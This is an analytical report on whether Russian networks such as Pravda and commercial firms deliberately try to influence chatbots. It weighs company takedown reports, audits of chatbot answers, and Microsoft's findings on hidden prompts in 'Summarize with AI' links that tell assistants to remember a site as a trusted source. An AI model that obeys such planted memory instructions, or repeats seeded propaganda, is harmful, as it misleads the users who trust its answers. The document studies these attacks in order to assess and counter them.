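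The campaign may have begun to work between April and July, since the firm kept publishing and other sites may have begun to link to its pages. But the change in results could also reflect differences between the tests, which used different questions and mostly different chatbots. Neither of the spring tests covered Perplexity or Copilot, so Gemini is the only system that went from no citations to some. Drop Site's question was very close to the subject Allyvia specialises in, while Axios asked about a topic that every major news organisation has covered. Even without Allyvia, Perplexity might have answered "Yes".

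There is less evidence that the sites reached training data. Drop Site found 912 captures of them in Common Crawl between January and June 2026, including 220 from Paxpoint. Common Crawl collects two billion pages a month, so that is about one capture in 13 million. Drop Site also asked questions that did not seem to trigger a web search, and found signs of the sites' material in answers from Gemini and Copilot but not from ChatGPT or Claude. NoonPost cautions that the material could have come through a search the user couldn't see, so the result doesn't show that any developer trained a model on the sites.

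The failed tests in March and April are the most useful for judging intent. By then a professional firm had spent about half a year on a campaign whose contract named GPT conversations, yet reporters who knew exactly which sites to look for found no effect. An investigator who hadn't seen the contract and took those results as a sign of innocence would have been wrong. For the same reason, a chatbot's failure to cite Pravda sites is weak evidence that their operators don't want it to.

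### John Mark Dougan's remarks

Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who now produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "from the Russian perspective, we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) quote him in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NewsGuard's main report on the Pravda network, and write that the talk "foreshadowed" the infection of Western chatbots with the network's claims.

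Dougan gave the talk in January 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez, writing in March 2025, dated it to "last January". The Washington Post's *Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (April 2025) also places the remark in January, in a discussion that Russian media uploaded to YouTube. Euromaidan Press gives the date as January 2024, probably because it misread "last January". This error makes Dougan seem to have predicted the campaign a year in advance.

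Correctly dated, the remark looks much less like a prediction. The Pravda sites for Western countries had been running since the summer of 2023, so Dougan was saying nothing new about them. A NewsGuard audit from June 2024, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, had already found chatbots repeating false stories from Dougan's own websites. When he told officials seven months later that "we" could change AI, he may have been repeating what NewsGuard, a US company, had said about him.

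Those websites belong to a separate operation called CopyCop, or Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) judges that Dougan "very likely" runs its sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and from a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The sites mostly pose as local news outlets. CopyCop's operators use their own copies of Meta's Llama models to rewrite real news stories, and some of the sites carry invented scandals about Western politicians. CopyCop publishes far less than Pravda. In 2024 NewsGuard linked 167 sites to Dougan's network and counted over 50,000 articles in a year.

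Recorded Future does report one connection: the Pravda network, which VIGINUM calls Portal Kombat, routinely amplifies CopyCop's stories. But the copying is automatic, so one of Dougan's stories could appear on every Pravda site without any contact between him and TigerWeb.

His advice also fits his own sites better than Pravda's. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* quotes another of his conference remarks, that the more diverse the information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". His sites rewrite articles with a language model, which produces more diverse text than Pravda's practice of putting the same TASS report on dozens of sites.

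The remarks are decent evidence that Dougan himself wanted to influence models by January 2025, through training as well as search. However, Recorded Future's summary of CopyCop's objectives lists undermining support for Ukraine and dividing Western countries, but does not mention language models. The remarks are much weaker evidence of the intent behind the Pravda sites, because "we can" describes a possibility and Dougan doesn't mention those sites in the lines that NewsGuard and The Decoder quote. The remarks do show that the idea was circulating among people who work for the Russian state, which makes it slightly more likely that whoever commissions the Pravda sites had heard it and liked it.

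### Reasons to boast

Dougan had good reasons to exaggerate. He was addressing Russian officials, and the GRU reportedly helped pay for the equipment that runs CopyCop's language models. CopyCop's operators also seem to enjoy the attention of Western researchers. On 7 March 2025, the day after NewsGuard published its Pravda report, they registered a domain for a site called "News Guard Parody".

Commercial operators make similar claims. SparkFire claims a 45% "conversion rate", which The Intercept takes to mean that the messages persuaded almost half of the people who received them. Marketers also use "conversion" for much smaller actions, such as clicking on a link. Res, the AI citation company behind the Hanover Institute's original llms.txt file, advertises that, by its own measurements, a client went from appearing in 14% of relevant AI answers to 75% after six weeks of publishing. Parscale's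 team claimed success in April, but neither the Washington Examiner nor Axios could find any at the time.

None of these claims comes with data an outsider could check, and each comes from someone who benefits if clients believe it. Some may still be true, but they fit the pattern of exaggeration that Alyukov and colleagues describe in Kremlin campaigns. An investigator should therefore not use an operator's claim of success as evidence that a campaign worked.

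The people who expose these campaigns can gain from exaggeration too. When NewsGuard published its Pravda audit, it also launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations. That doesn't make the audit wrong, but NewsGuard and the propagandist Dougan both benefit if readers accept Sadeghi and Blachez's statement that the results are "validating Dougan's promise".

A boast about success can still be useful evidence about aims, because it shows what the speaker thinks the listener wants to hear. Dougan apparently expected Russian officials to like the idea of changing Western AI. If he was right, a contractor could win money in Moscow by promising to do it, whether or not the attempt worked, and an operator could start "grooming" chatbots mainly to please a client.

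### Documents about the Pravda network

None of the main investigations of the Pravda network quotes a contract, budget or internal plan that states what its sites are for. The American Sunlight Project inferred the purpose from the sites themselves, and NewsGuard relied on chatbots' answers and Dougan's talk.

The Decoder links the network to a 2023 statement by President Putin, who announced more investment in AI to counter what he called "selective, biased" Western search engines and generative models. This is good evidence that the Kremlin cared about the output of language models around the time the Western Pravda sites appeared. However, investing in AI at home is different from feeding text to American models, and nothing in the statement suggests a plan to feed them text.

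The Social Design Agency's leaked plan is closer to what an investigator would want, because it shows that at least one Kremlin contractor has put the "training" of AI platforms in writing. But the firm has no known role in the Pravda sites, and the plan is for 2026, by which time the idea was already widely known.

The Clock Tower X case is clearer than the Pravda case partly because US law required the firm to publish its contract. A web company in Crimea has no such duty, so the lack of a document about Pravda counts for very little against the grooming claim. The claim still lacks direct evidence, however, and Dougan's remarks can't provide it. An invoice, task list or message to a developer from TigerWeb or its client could provide it if the document mentioned chatbots. A document from before February 2025 would be most valuable, because later ones might repeat the flattering account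 of the operators' work that the American Sunlight Project's report gave that month.

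## Evidence from platform and AI company investigations

Companies sometimes hold private documents that can help establish intent, and nobody has found such documents for the Pravda network. For example, propagandists ask ChatGPT to polish reports for their managers and translate their sales pitches, and OpenAI can read what they typed. None of the aims OpenAI described in its February, June and August 2026 reports on influence operations was to change what chatbots tell people. Microsoft has published much better evidence of that aim, but its evidence concerns ordinary businesses.

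### What companies can see

| Record | Who holds it | What it mostly shows | What would point to an aim to influence models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login times, locations and payments | Any company with user accounts | Who runs the operation | A payment for help with AI citations |
| Prompts, drafts and uploaded files | AI companies | What the operator wants done | A request to get pages cited by chatbots, or a report to a client that counts citations |
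| Crawler logs | AI and search companies | Which pages the company copied, and when | Almost nothing, because crawlers visit any open site |
| Retrieval logs | AI companies whose chatbots search the web | Which pages a chatbot used in an answer | Almost nothing on their own |
| The operator's own test questions | AI companies | What the operator wanted to know | Repeated questions about the operator's own stories, with changes to the site in between |

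Login records mainly help with attribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, which drafted emails offering American officials paid consulting work. The people drafting them wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. That suggests where they were, but the emails themselves led OpenAI to suspect an attempt to recruit informants.

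Crawler and retrieval logs show whether a text reached a model. Outsiders need this information because, according to Lawfare, a false claim in a chatbot's answer is "essentially untraceable" for consumers and most misinformation specialists. But the logs would look the same whether the publisher wanted the chatbot to use the page or had never thought about it.

Operators are most likely to reveal an aim in their prompts. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the Russians behind one campaign used ChatGPT to update their bosses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described a fake job-application scheme in which possible contractors used ChatGPT to draft what looked like messages asking the main operators about payments.

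An instruction to a chatbot is better evidence of purpose than a speech like John Mark Dougan's, because the writer needs a usable result and isn't expecting an audience. A status report falls between the two, because its author wrote it in private but may have had reason to exaggerate to a boss who controls next year's budget.

### Purposes that operators typed

Prompts can reveal a purpose that readers could not infer from the published text. One ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, produced an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user had told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team, though a reader might have thought it was to please Angola.

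A user linked to Chinese law enforcement revealed much more by asking ChatGPT to edit regular reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, at least one of which was meant to manipulate a search function. The operators said they had created dozens of copies of the dissident Hui Bo's X account so that people searching for him would find the fakes.

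Similarly, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese contractor's work report that discussed how to use Facebook's recommendation systems to reach new audiences. Operators evidently write down plans for influencing software when they have them.

OpenAI mentions no such plan for chatbots' answers in either case. The law enforcement unit measured its success in posts, shares and comments. It counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which got more than 300 shares or comments. This is modest evidence that chatbots weren't a priority for the unit, though OpenAI described only some of the tactics.

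The February report also describes a user who worked for Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, including running social media accounts, a website for "investigative journalism" about Africa, and paid articles in French-language media. The user also worked on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which would have cost up to $600,000 a year. The services OpenAI lists do not include influencing AI systems, although the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor whose plans leaked, listed it as a separate item. So we shouldn't assume that every Russian contractor sells it.

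OpenAI treated these claims with caution. It could not find any activity in Africa that matched Rybar's pitches, but it corroborated part of the Chinese reports. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the same campaign, which had reportedly launched an unusual hashtag. OpenAI's investigators then found the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. An investigator could similarly check a stated plan to influence chatbots by looking for the pages it describes.

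Some evidence supports one of the rival explanations for the Pravda network, that its operators are trying to impress whoever pays them. In a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, operators had instructions to publish 20 posts a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. OpenAI thought the campaign seemed designed to create "the appearance of online engagement, rather than actually achieving it". If the Pravda operators work under similar instructions, they could publish millions of articles without caring who or what reads them.

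### The International Burke Institute

At first, the International Burke Institute (IBI) looks like a site that may have been built to influence chatbots. It calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel, and publishes academic articles and an index that ranks countries by their "sovereignty". OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the IBI and very likely originated in Russia.

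The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the site. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. One study of migration policy appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, none of whom had heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

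OpenAI inferred "a desire to make the IBI website look more legitimate" from the copied articles. It described the broader operation as an effort to "manufacture authority", hide the source of favoured narratives and build assets that the operators could expand later. It did not mention chatbots, crawlers or search engines as an audience.

An appearance of authority could be useful with either AI systems or human readers. Brad Parscale's team concluded from its own experiment that AI platforms prefer text that is well sourced and factual in tone, as stolen scholarship is. But a think tank with famous names also impresses journalists, and the operators were clearly looking for human readers, since their replies to real people on Substack typically asked them to follow the institute's channel.

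OpenAI could also learn more about the promotion than about the website, because it had the prompts of people who wrote posts, while whoever built the site apparently didn't use ChatGPT. The builders may have had plans for chatbots that the promoters never mentioned or never knew about. OpenAI could have checked how often ChatGPT had retrieved the institute's pages, but it published no such figure.

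It is also unclear whose purpose needs to be established. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" Le Monde's account of it, which was based on OpenAI's findings.

### Written by AI or written for AI

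News coverage often fails to distinguish the use of AI to write propaganda from attempts to feed propaganda to AI systems. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* continues with "on ChatGPT", which suggests that the Russians were trying to get false claims into the chatbot's answers. But the article describes people using ChatGPT to promote the Burke Institute.

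Operators can use AI to write content, aim content at AI models, or do both. The Pravda sites copy and translate other people's posts, so they hardly need a language model to write anything, whether or not their operators want to influence one. The Hanover Institute, the Israeli-funded site with question headlines, was probably both written by AI and meant partly for AI. CopyCop, Dougan's network, certainly uses AI to write, but that doesn't show whether its content is meant for AI.

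CopyCop's articles have given outsiders a rare look at its operators' instructions. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 of its French articles from 84 websites and found traces of prompts on 50 of the sites. One article still contained the language model's ten-point checklist of how it had followed its instructions. The steps included rewriting a source text in French, removing references to other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and saying something positive about Vladimir Putin.

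None of the ten points concerns chatbots or search engines, and one may even make the articles less attractive to an AI system looking for sources. Only 11% of the sentences in an average CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the researchers' sample of mainstream French articles. This counts slightly against the idea that the operators were tailoring their text for retrieval. The ten points are little help in establishing why the operators built the sites, because they had no need to explain their purpose to a model that was rewriting articles.

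Investigators can mainly infer from AI-written text that it took little effort to produce. It may also suggest that the operators know a fair amount about language models, which makes it more likely that they have thought of influencing one. But using AI is weak evidence of such knowledge, because more than a billion people were using it by 2026.

An operation exposed by an AI company may still publish human-written work, though readers can assume that all its text is AI-generated. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russians appeared to control through an invented identity. Much of what it published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. If so, even honest answers from them would not have told an investigator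 the centre's purpose.

### Hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described website publishers whose own words leave little doubt that they wanted to influence AI systems. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI and links to a chatbot with a prompt already filled in. On some sites, the prompt also tells the chatbot to do something else, such as remember a certain blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics".

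The instruction targets the assistant's memory, where some chatbots save a user's details and preferences for later conversations. If it works, a single click could make the chatbot favour that blog months later, after the user has forgotten the button. Microsoft researchers reviewed links in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including health services, financial sites and a security vendor.

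The extra instruction is strong evidence of intent because the button would work without it. As with other hidden commands, search engine optimisation can't explain it. Microsoft also traced the practice to ready-made tools, one of which was marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Some site owners may have installed such a tool without reading the prompt, but they would still have had to ignore what the tool was for.

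The evidence is much weaker on how common this is and whether it works. Microsoft did not say how many links it had examined. It advises customers to search their own email for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". If its researchers searched the same way, they would have found only the companies that stated their aim most openly. Microsoft reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who spends millions on a chatbot's biased advice is hypothetical.

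The technique Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning" does not poison training data. The prompt reaches one user's assistant at a time, and only if that user clicks. Microsoft found real companies behind every case, not hackers or scammers, so the findings show that these businesses want to influence chatbots badly enough to deceive their visitors. The findings provide almost no evidence about whether the Pravda operators also want to influence chatbots.

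Microsoft's evidence does have one big advantage over OpenAI's, because other people can look for more of it. Microsoft withheld the companies' names, but the buttons are on public websites, and anyone who hovers over one can read the prompt in the link.

### Why companies' silence is weak evidence

A propagandist can influence ChatGPT without an OpenAI account by publishing a web page that crawlers can access. The Pravda network's copying software could run for years without anyone using a chatbot, in which case OpenAI would have no account to ban and no prompts to quote. Reports on banned accounts mostly describe propagandists who use AI as a tool, because their use leaves records.

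Even those people leave only some of their records with any one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. The Chinese law enforcement user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that an operator can run on their own computers. Someone planning to manipulate ChatGPT might well prefer to discuss it with a model that OpenAI can't monitor.

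OpenAI can ban an account without establishing what its content was for. It does not allow access from Russia or China, and the accounts in several of these cases used VPNs to get around that, so it could have banned them for this alone. It usually hedges its judgements about purpose with phrases such as "suggests" and "appears to", and we should read those judgements as an analyst's opinion rather than as the grounds for the ban.

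Google might be expected to know more, since it runs both a search index and a chatbot. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a survey by Google's threat analysts of pro-Russian influence operations, describes generative AI as something operators use for planning, research and content. It cites the Pravda network, which briefly pushed stories about a Russian drone incursion into Poland, as an example of how quickly such operations respond to events. In another report, Google writes that it has not observed "direct attacks on frontier models" by government-grade hacking groups, but publishing web pages for crawlers to collect would probably not count as a direct attack.

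Companies also choose what to publish. They have more incentive to report that they banned accounts, which makes them look vigilant, than that propagandists changed their chatbot's answers, which would make the product look unreliable. In the June 2026 report, OpenAI was also investigating a campaign against itself, in which fake accounts claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false", which is probably right, but nobody outside the company can check the logs.

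All this limits what we can infer when a company doesn't mention an aim to influence chatbots. Suppose OpenAI had a one in four chance of finding and reporting such an aim if the Burke Institute's operators had it. Its silence should then reduce our odds that they had it by only a quarter. I think the chance is lower for the Pravda network, which may never have used ChatGPT.

### Records worth sharing

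Retrieval logs would settle some of the arguments about the Pravda network's effects. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could publish how often their chatbots used its pages each month and on which subjects, without revealing anything about individual users. These counts would help show whether chatbots cite the sites widely or, as Alyukov and colleagues found, almost only in answers to narrow questions. They would not show what the network's operators intended.

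For that, the companies would have to look for signs that the operators had been testing chatbots. VIGINUM has published technical details of the network's servers, which an AI company could compare with its login records. If an account connected to those servers had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about stories on the Pravda sites, and the sites had then changed in response to the answers, the case for grooming would be very strong. As with internal documents, records from before the American Sunlight Project's report would be the most useful, because after it the operators might have asked chatbots about the sites only out of curiosity about their own publicity.

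The companies that sell AI visibility may have even better records. OpenAttribution's *Measuring content influence in AI assistants* (2026) describes how they repeatedly send the same questions to several chatbots and count how often the answers mention or cite a client. Someone has to choose those questions. Res, whose founder worked for Piro on the Israeli account, sells AI citations and reports clients' results as a share of relevant AI answers. If Res kept a list of questions for the Hanover Institute that included "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?", there would be little doubt about intent.

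## What tests of model outputs can and cannot show

Outsiders can't read an AI company's logs, but they can question its chatbot and examine the answers. These tests, known as audits, have produced most of the numbers in the argument over LLM grooming. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network 33% of the time, and took this as confirmation that the network is aimed at AI models. In October, Alyukov and colleagues reported a rate of 5% and concluded that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflect "information gaps, not manipulation".

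Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, because an audit shows what chatbots do with a publisher's text, which is only weak evidence of what the publisher intended.

### How an audit produces its number

An auditor picks some claims, writes questions about them, and asks several chatbots each question, often more than once because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. People or another model then sort the answers into categories. The headline figure is the number of answers in one category divided by some total, and every earlier step can change it a lot.

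Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They asked about each claim in three styles: a neutral "innocent" question, a "leading" question that presupposed the claim was true and asked for details, and a "malign" question meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The published percentages work out to 151 of the 450 answers repeating the claim, 82 not addressing it and 217 debunking it.

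The network had spread every one of these claims, so 33% is a failure rate on questions chosen for their difficulty. Choosing hard questions is a sensible way to look for faults, but the resulting rate is very weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian propaganda.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, and NewsGuard published only a combined rate of 33%, so the rate for neutral questions could be much lower. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they received cited a Pravda site. They used fewer chatbots and ran their test later, so the word "why" may not account for the whole difference.

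The measured failure rate also depends on the rule for coding answers. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". In an earlier NewsGuard audit of stories from John Mark Dougan's fake local news sites, 152 of the 570 answers repeated a false story outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. The failure rate is 27% if only the outright repetitions count as failures, and 32% if those with disclaimers count too.

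The last choice is whether to count refusals in the denominator. In that audit, the chatbots refused to respond 144 times. If we leave out the refusals, because they neither spread a falsehood nor correct one, the rate rises to 42%. The same 570 answers can therefore produce three different headline figures. Leaving out non-responses in the March 2025 audit would raise its figure from 34% to 41%.

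It is also hard to tell where a chatbot got a false claim. Only 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles that spread the claims. Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources at all, so the share among the other eight was about 16%. Some answers that debunked a claim also listed Pravda articles as sources. False answers without such links may have come from Pravda pages that the chatbot didn't credit, from the outlets that the network copies, or from training.

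### A smaller test with a much lower figure

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were general questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five matched very specific Pravda stories, such as one about the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of links.

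Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support the claim. Of the other 30, ten described the claim as unverified, ten presented "conflicting reports", nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and only one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation.

Under NewsGuard's coding rule, the first two of those groups might have counted as misinformation, which would raise the failure rate from 5% to about 10%. More answers might count if we could recode those without Pravda links, but the rule alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 5% and 33%. The neutral wording must explain a good part of it, and the choice of chatbots may too.

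Timing may have helped too. NewsGuard had published its report, which corrected several of the false claims, almost seven weeks before the second test. A chatbot that searched the web in late April could find those corrections, which made the five borrowed questions easier.

The two audits are much closer on citations, at 12% and 8%, than on false claims. Alyukov and colleagues also found that the two problems barely overlapped. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and Grok-2 for the other six. The 8% figure is therefore an average over chatbots that differed widely, with Copilot citing Pravda in 27% of its answers and ChatGPT in none.

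### The criticisms of NewsGuard

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard's earlier audit for publishing neither its full set of prompts nor a coding scheme, relying on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They add in Al Jazeera that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts with journalists.

The complaint about the prompts is right and serious, because nobody can repeat a test without its questions. The other complaints are partly right. NewsGuard did publish its three scoring categories, under which an answer that classed the claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, while one with only a weaker caution counted as a failure. NewsGuard did try to get around safeguards, but only in some of the malign prompts, which made up a third of the total.

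NewsGuard does not seem to have published a direct reply, but its staff had already written about data voids, and their position is closer to their critics' than the dispute suggests. Before the Pravda audit, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, argued in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news on a subject that models can reach. In June 2025, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi distinguished in Lawfare between false stories that spread so widely that they end up in search results and "direct, deliberate attempts to corrupt these systems". Sadeghi put the stories of Storm-1516, the operation linked to Dougan, in the first group and the Pravda network in the second.

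Both sides agree that chatbots cite Pravda sites when better sources are missing. They disagree about why somebody published the pages, which neither audit tested. Sadeghi's distinction is also hard to apply to NewsGuard's own data. One of the 15 claims in the Pravda audit concerned a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Storm-1516 made the video, and the Pravda sites copied it. A chatbot's answer repeating the claim would look the same whether the claim had seeped in or someone had deliberately tried to corrupt the chatbot.

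The Lawfare article also says that chatbots repeated the claims "as fact" one-third of the time, although NewsGuard's figure includes answers that urged caution.

### Whether data voids rule out grooming

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, or gaps in coverage, and not because of manipulation. They reason that if the network had groomed the models, chatbots would cite it in answers to all sorts of questions. Instead, chatbots cited it almost only in answers to narrow questions where mainstream sources had little to offer.

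The second step is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than 416 answers might suggest. All 34 citations came from five of the 13 questions. Ten of the 13 were narrow, counting NewsGuard's, so five questions picked at random would all be narrow about 20% of the time. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between specific and general prompts, but its calculation uses all 416 answers. Instances of the same chatbot usually gave the same result, so asking Copilot one question eight times provides much less information than asking it eight different questions.

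One pair of questions is better evidence for voids than the statistics are. Copilot cited a Pravda site in all eight answers when the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, but in none when they asked the same thing about Ukraine. Journalists have debunked the Ukrainian version many times and have paid much less attention to the Armenian one. This is only one comparison, but it is what we'd expect if Copilot uses Pravda when it can find nothing better.

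This pattern doesn't rule out manipulation, because a publisher who filled voids on purpose would leave the same one. For example, according to the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), mainstream outlets have not reported that Russia captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, because Russia has not captured it. Every newly invented story starts in a void like this. Whoever invents the story creates the gap and fills it at the same time, and chatbots will find it only if someone asks a narrow question about it.

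Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that this one does. They point out that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and argue that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics. This is the paper's best argument about the network's aims, and it is based on what the network publishes rather than on chatbots' answers. It makes it less likely that the operator looks for voids one at a time, but it is weaker against the possibility that the operator publishes everything and expects some of it to fill a void, which is a reasonable plan when an extra article costs almost nothing.

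The audit also provides little evidence about training. Alyukov and colleagues describe grooming as a way to get falsehoods into training data, but they mainly test for it by counting links, which are a sign of retrieval. Their prompts asked for links, which probably encouraged the chatbots to search. Several of the stories were also very new. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit attributed the effigy story to a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, which was probably too late for the training data of most models in use that April. If older Pravda articles had changed what a model learned, the effect would appear as false answers without Pravda links, and the audit couldn't distinguish those from answers based on other sources or from falsehoods the model generated itself.

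Alyukov and colleagues show that, in the spring of 2025, four popular chatbots seldom endorsed these claims when asked neutrally, and that whether they cited the Pravda network depended heavily on the chatbot and the question. This is good evidence against the idea that Western chatbots are "infected" with the network's output, but weak evidence against the view that someone in Crimea or Moscow wants to infect them.

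NewsGuard makes the reverse mistake when it treats a high failure rate as confirmation of the network's purpose. The operators' intentions would have been the same even if the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested had repeated none of the claims.

### Why the 2026 audits disagree

Later audits use newer models and many more answers, but their results are even further apart.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the US and the EU have sanctioned. Demos asked models from five companies about the claims in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. Of the answers, 16.6% served the operation's interests, either by endorsing a claim or by treating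 the group as a legitimate voice in a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning readers about the source, and 52% rejected the claim in some way.

In October 2026, GDI reported that it had questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics it chose because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream media hardly cover them. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

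In November 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues at NATO's strategic communications centre published a study of Latvia's parliamentary election that analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and there was no rise before the vote.

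| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda sites, each asked in three styles | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33% of 450 |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 neutral questions, ten of them narrow | Supporting a false claim | 5% of 416 |
| The same | The same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% of 416 |
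| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Serving the group's interests | 16.6% of 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% of 128 each |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Questions about an election | Citing any hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 4.0% in Latvian |

Much of the difference between these results comes from what each audit counted. GDI counts an answer as "repeating" a claim even if it reports the claim with a warning. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, which seems to me a good answer. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. Those are about 20% and 34% of all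 128 answers. So the two models look equally bad if every repetition counts, but Mistral looks considerably worse if only claims presented as true count.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. GDI built its questions from known voids, so its 70% describes how models behave where good sources are scarcest, and multiplying it by the number of questions people ask chatbots would give a meaningless result. The Latvian study, by contrast, asked about an election, which many outlets cover, and counted sources instead of falsehoods. The study describes the answers as generally factual. Under its method, a chatbot that accurately quoted a Kremlin statement and linked to the Kremlin's website would count as citing a hostile source.

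Language probably explains some of the remaining differences. In an October 2025 study, ISD found that almost one-fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources, and Riddle Russia reports that the language of the question made little difference. The Latvian study found a large difference. ISD tested English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but not Russian, the language in which Russian state media publish most. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran a comparison during Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources.

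Using broad categories of source pushes the figures up further. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, looked at answers about global conflicts. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes its finding that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of them. A figure like that depends mostly on which outlets the auditor considers state-aligned and whether quoting one counts as spreading propaganda.

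Some tests measure whether chatbots do what users ask more than they measure influence. OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026) describes an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that chatbots would reproduce content from sanctioned Russian outlets for users in the EU who asked for it. This may matter for sanctions, but a user who asks for an RT article already knows its source.

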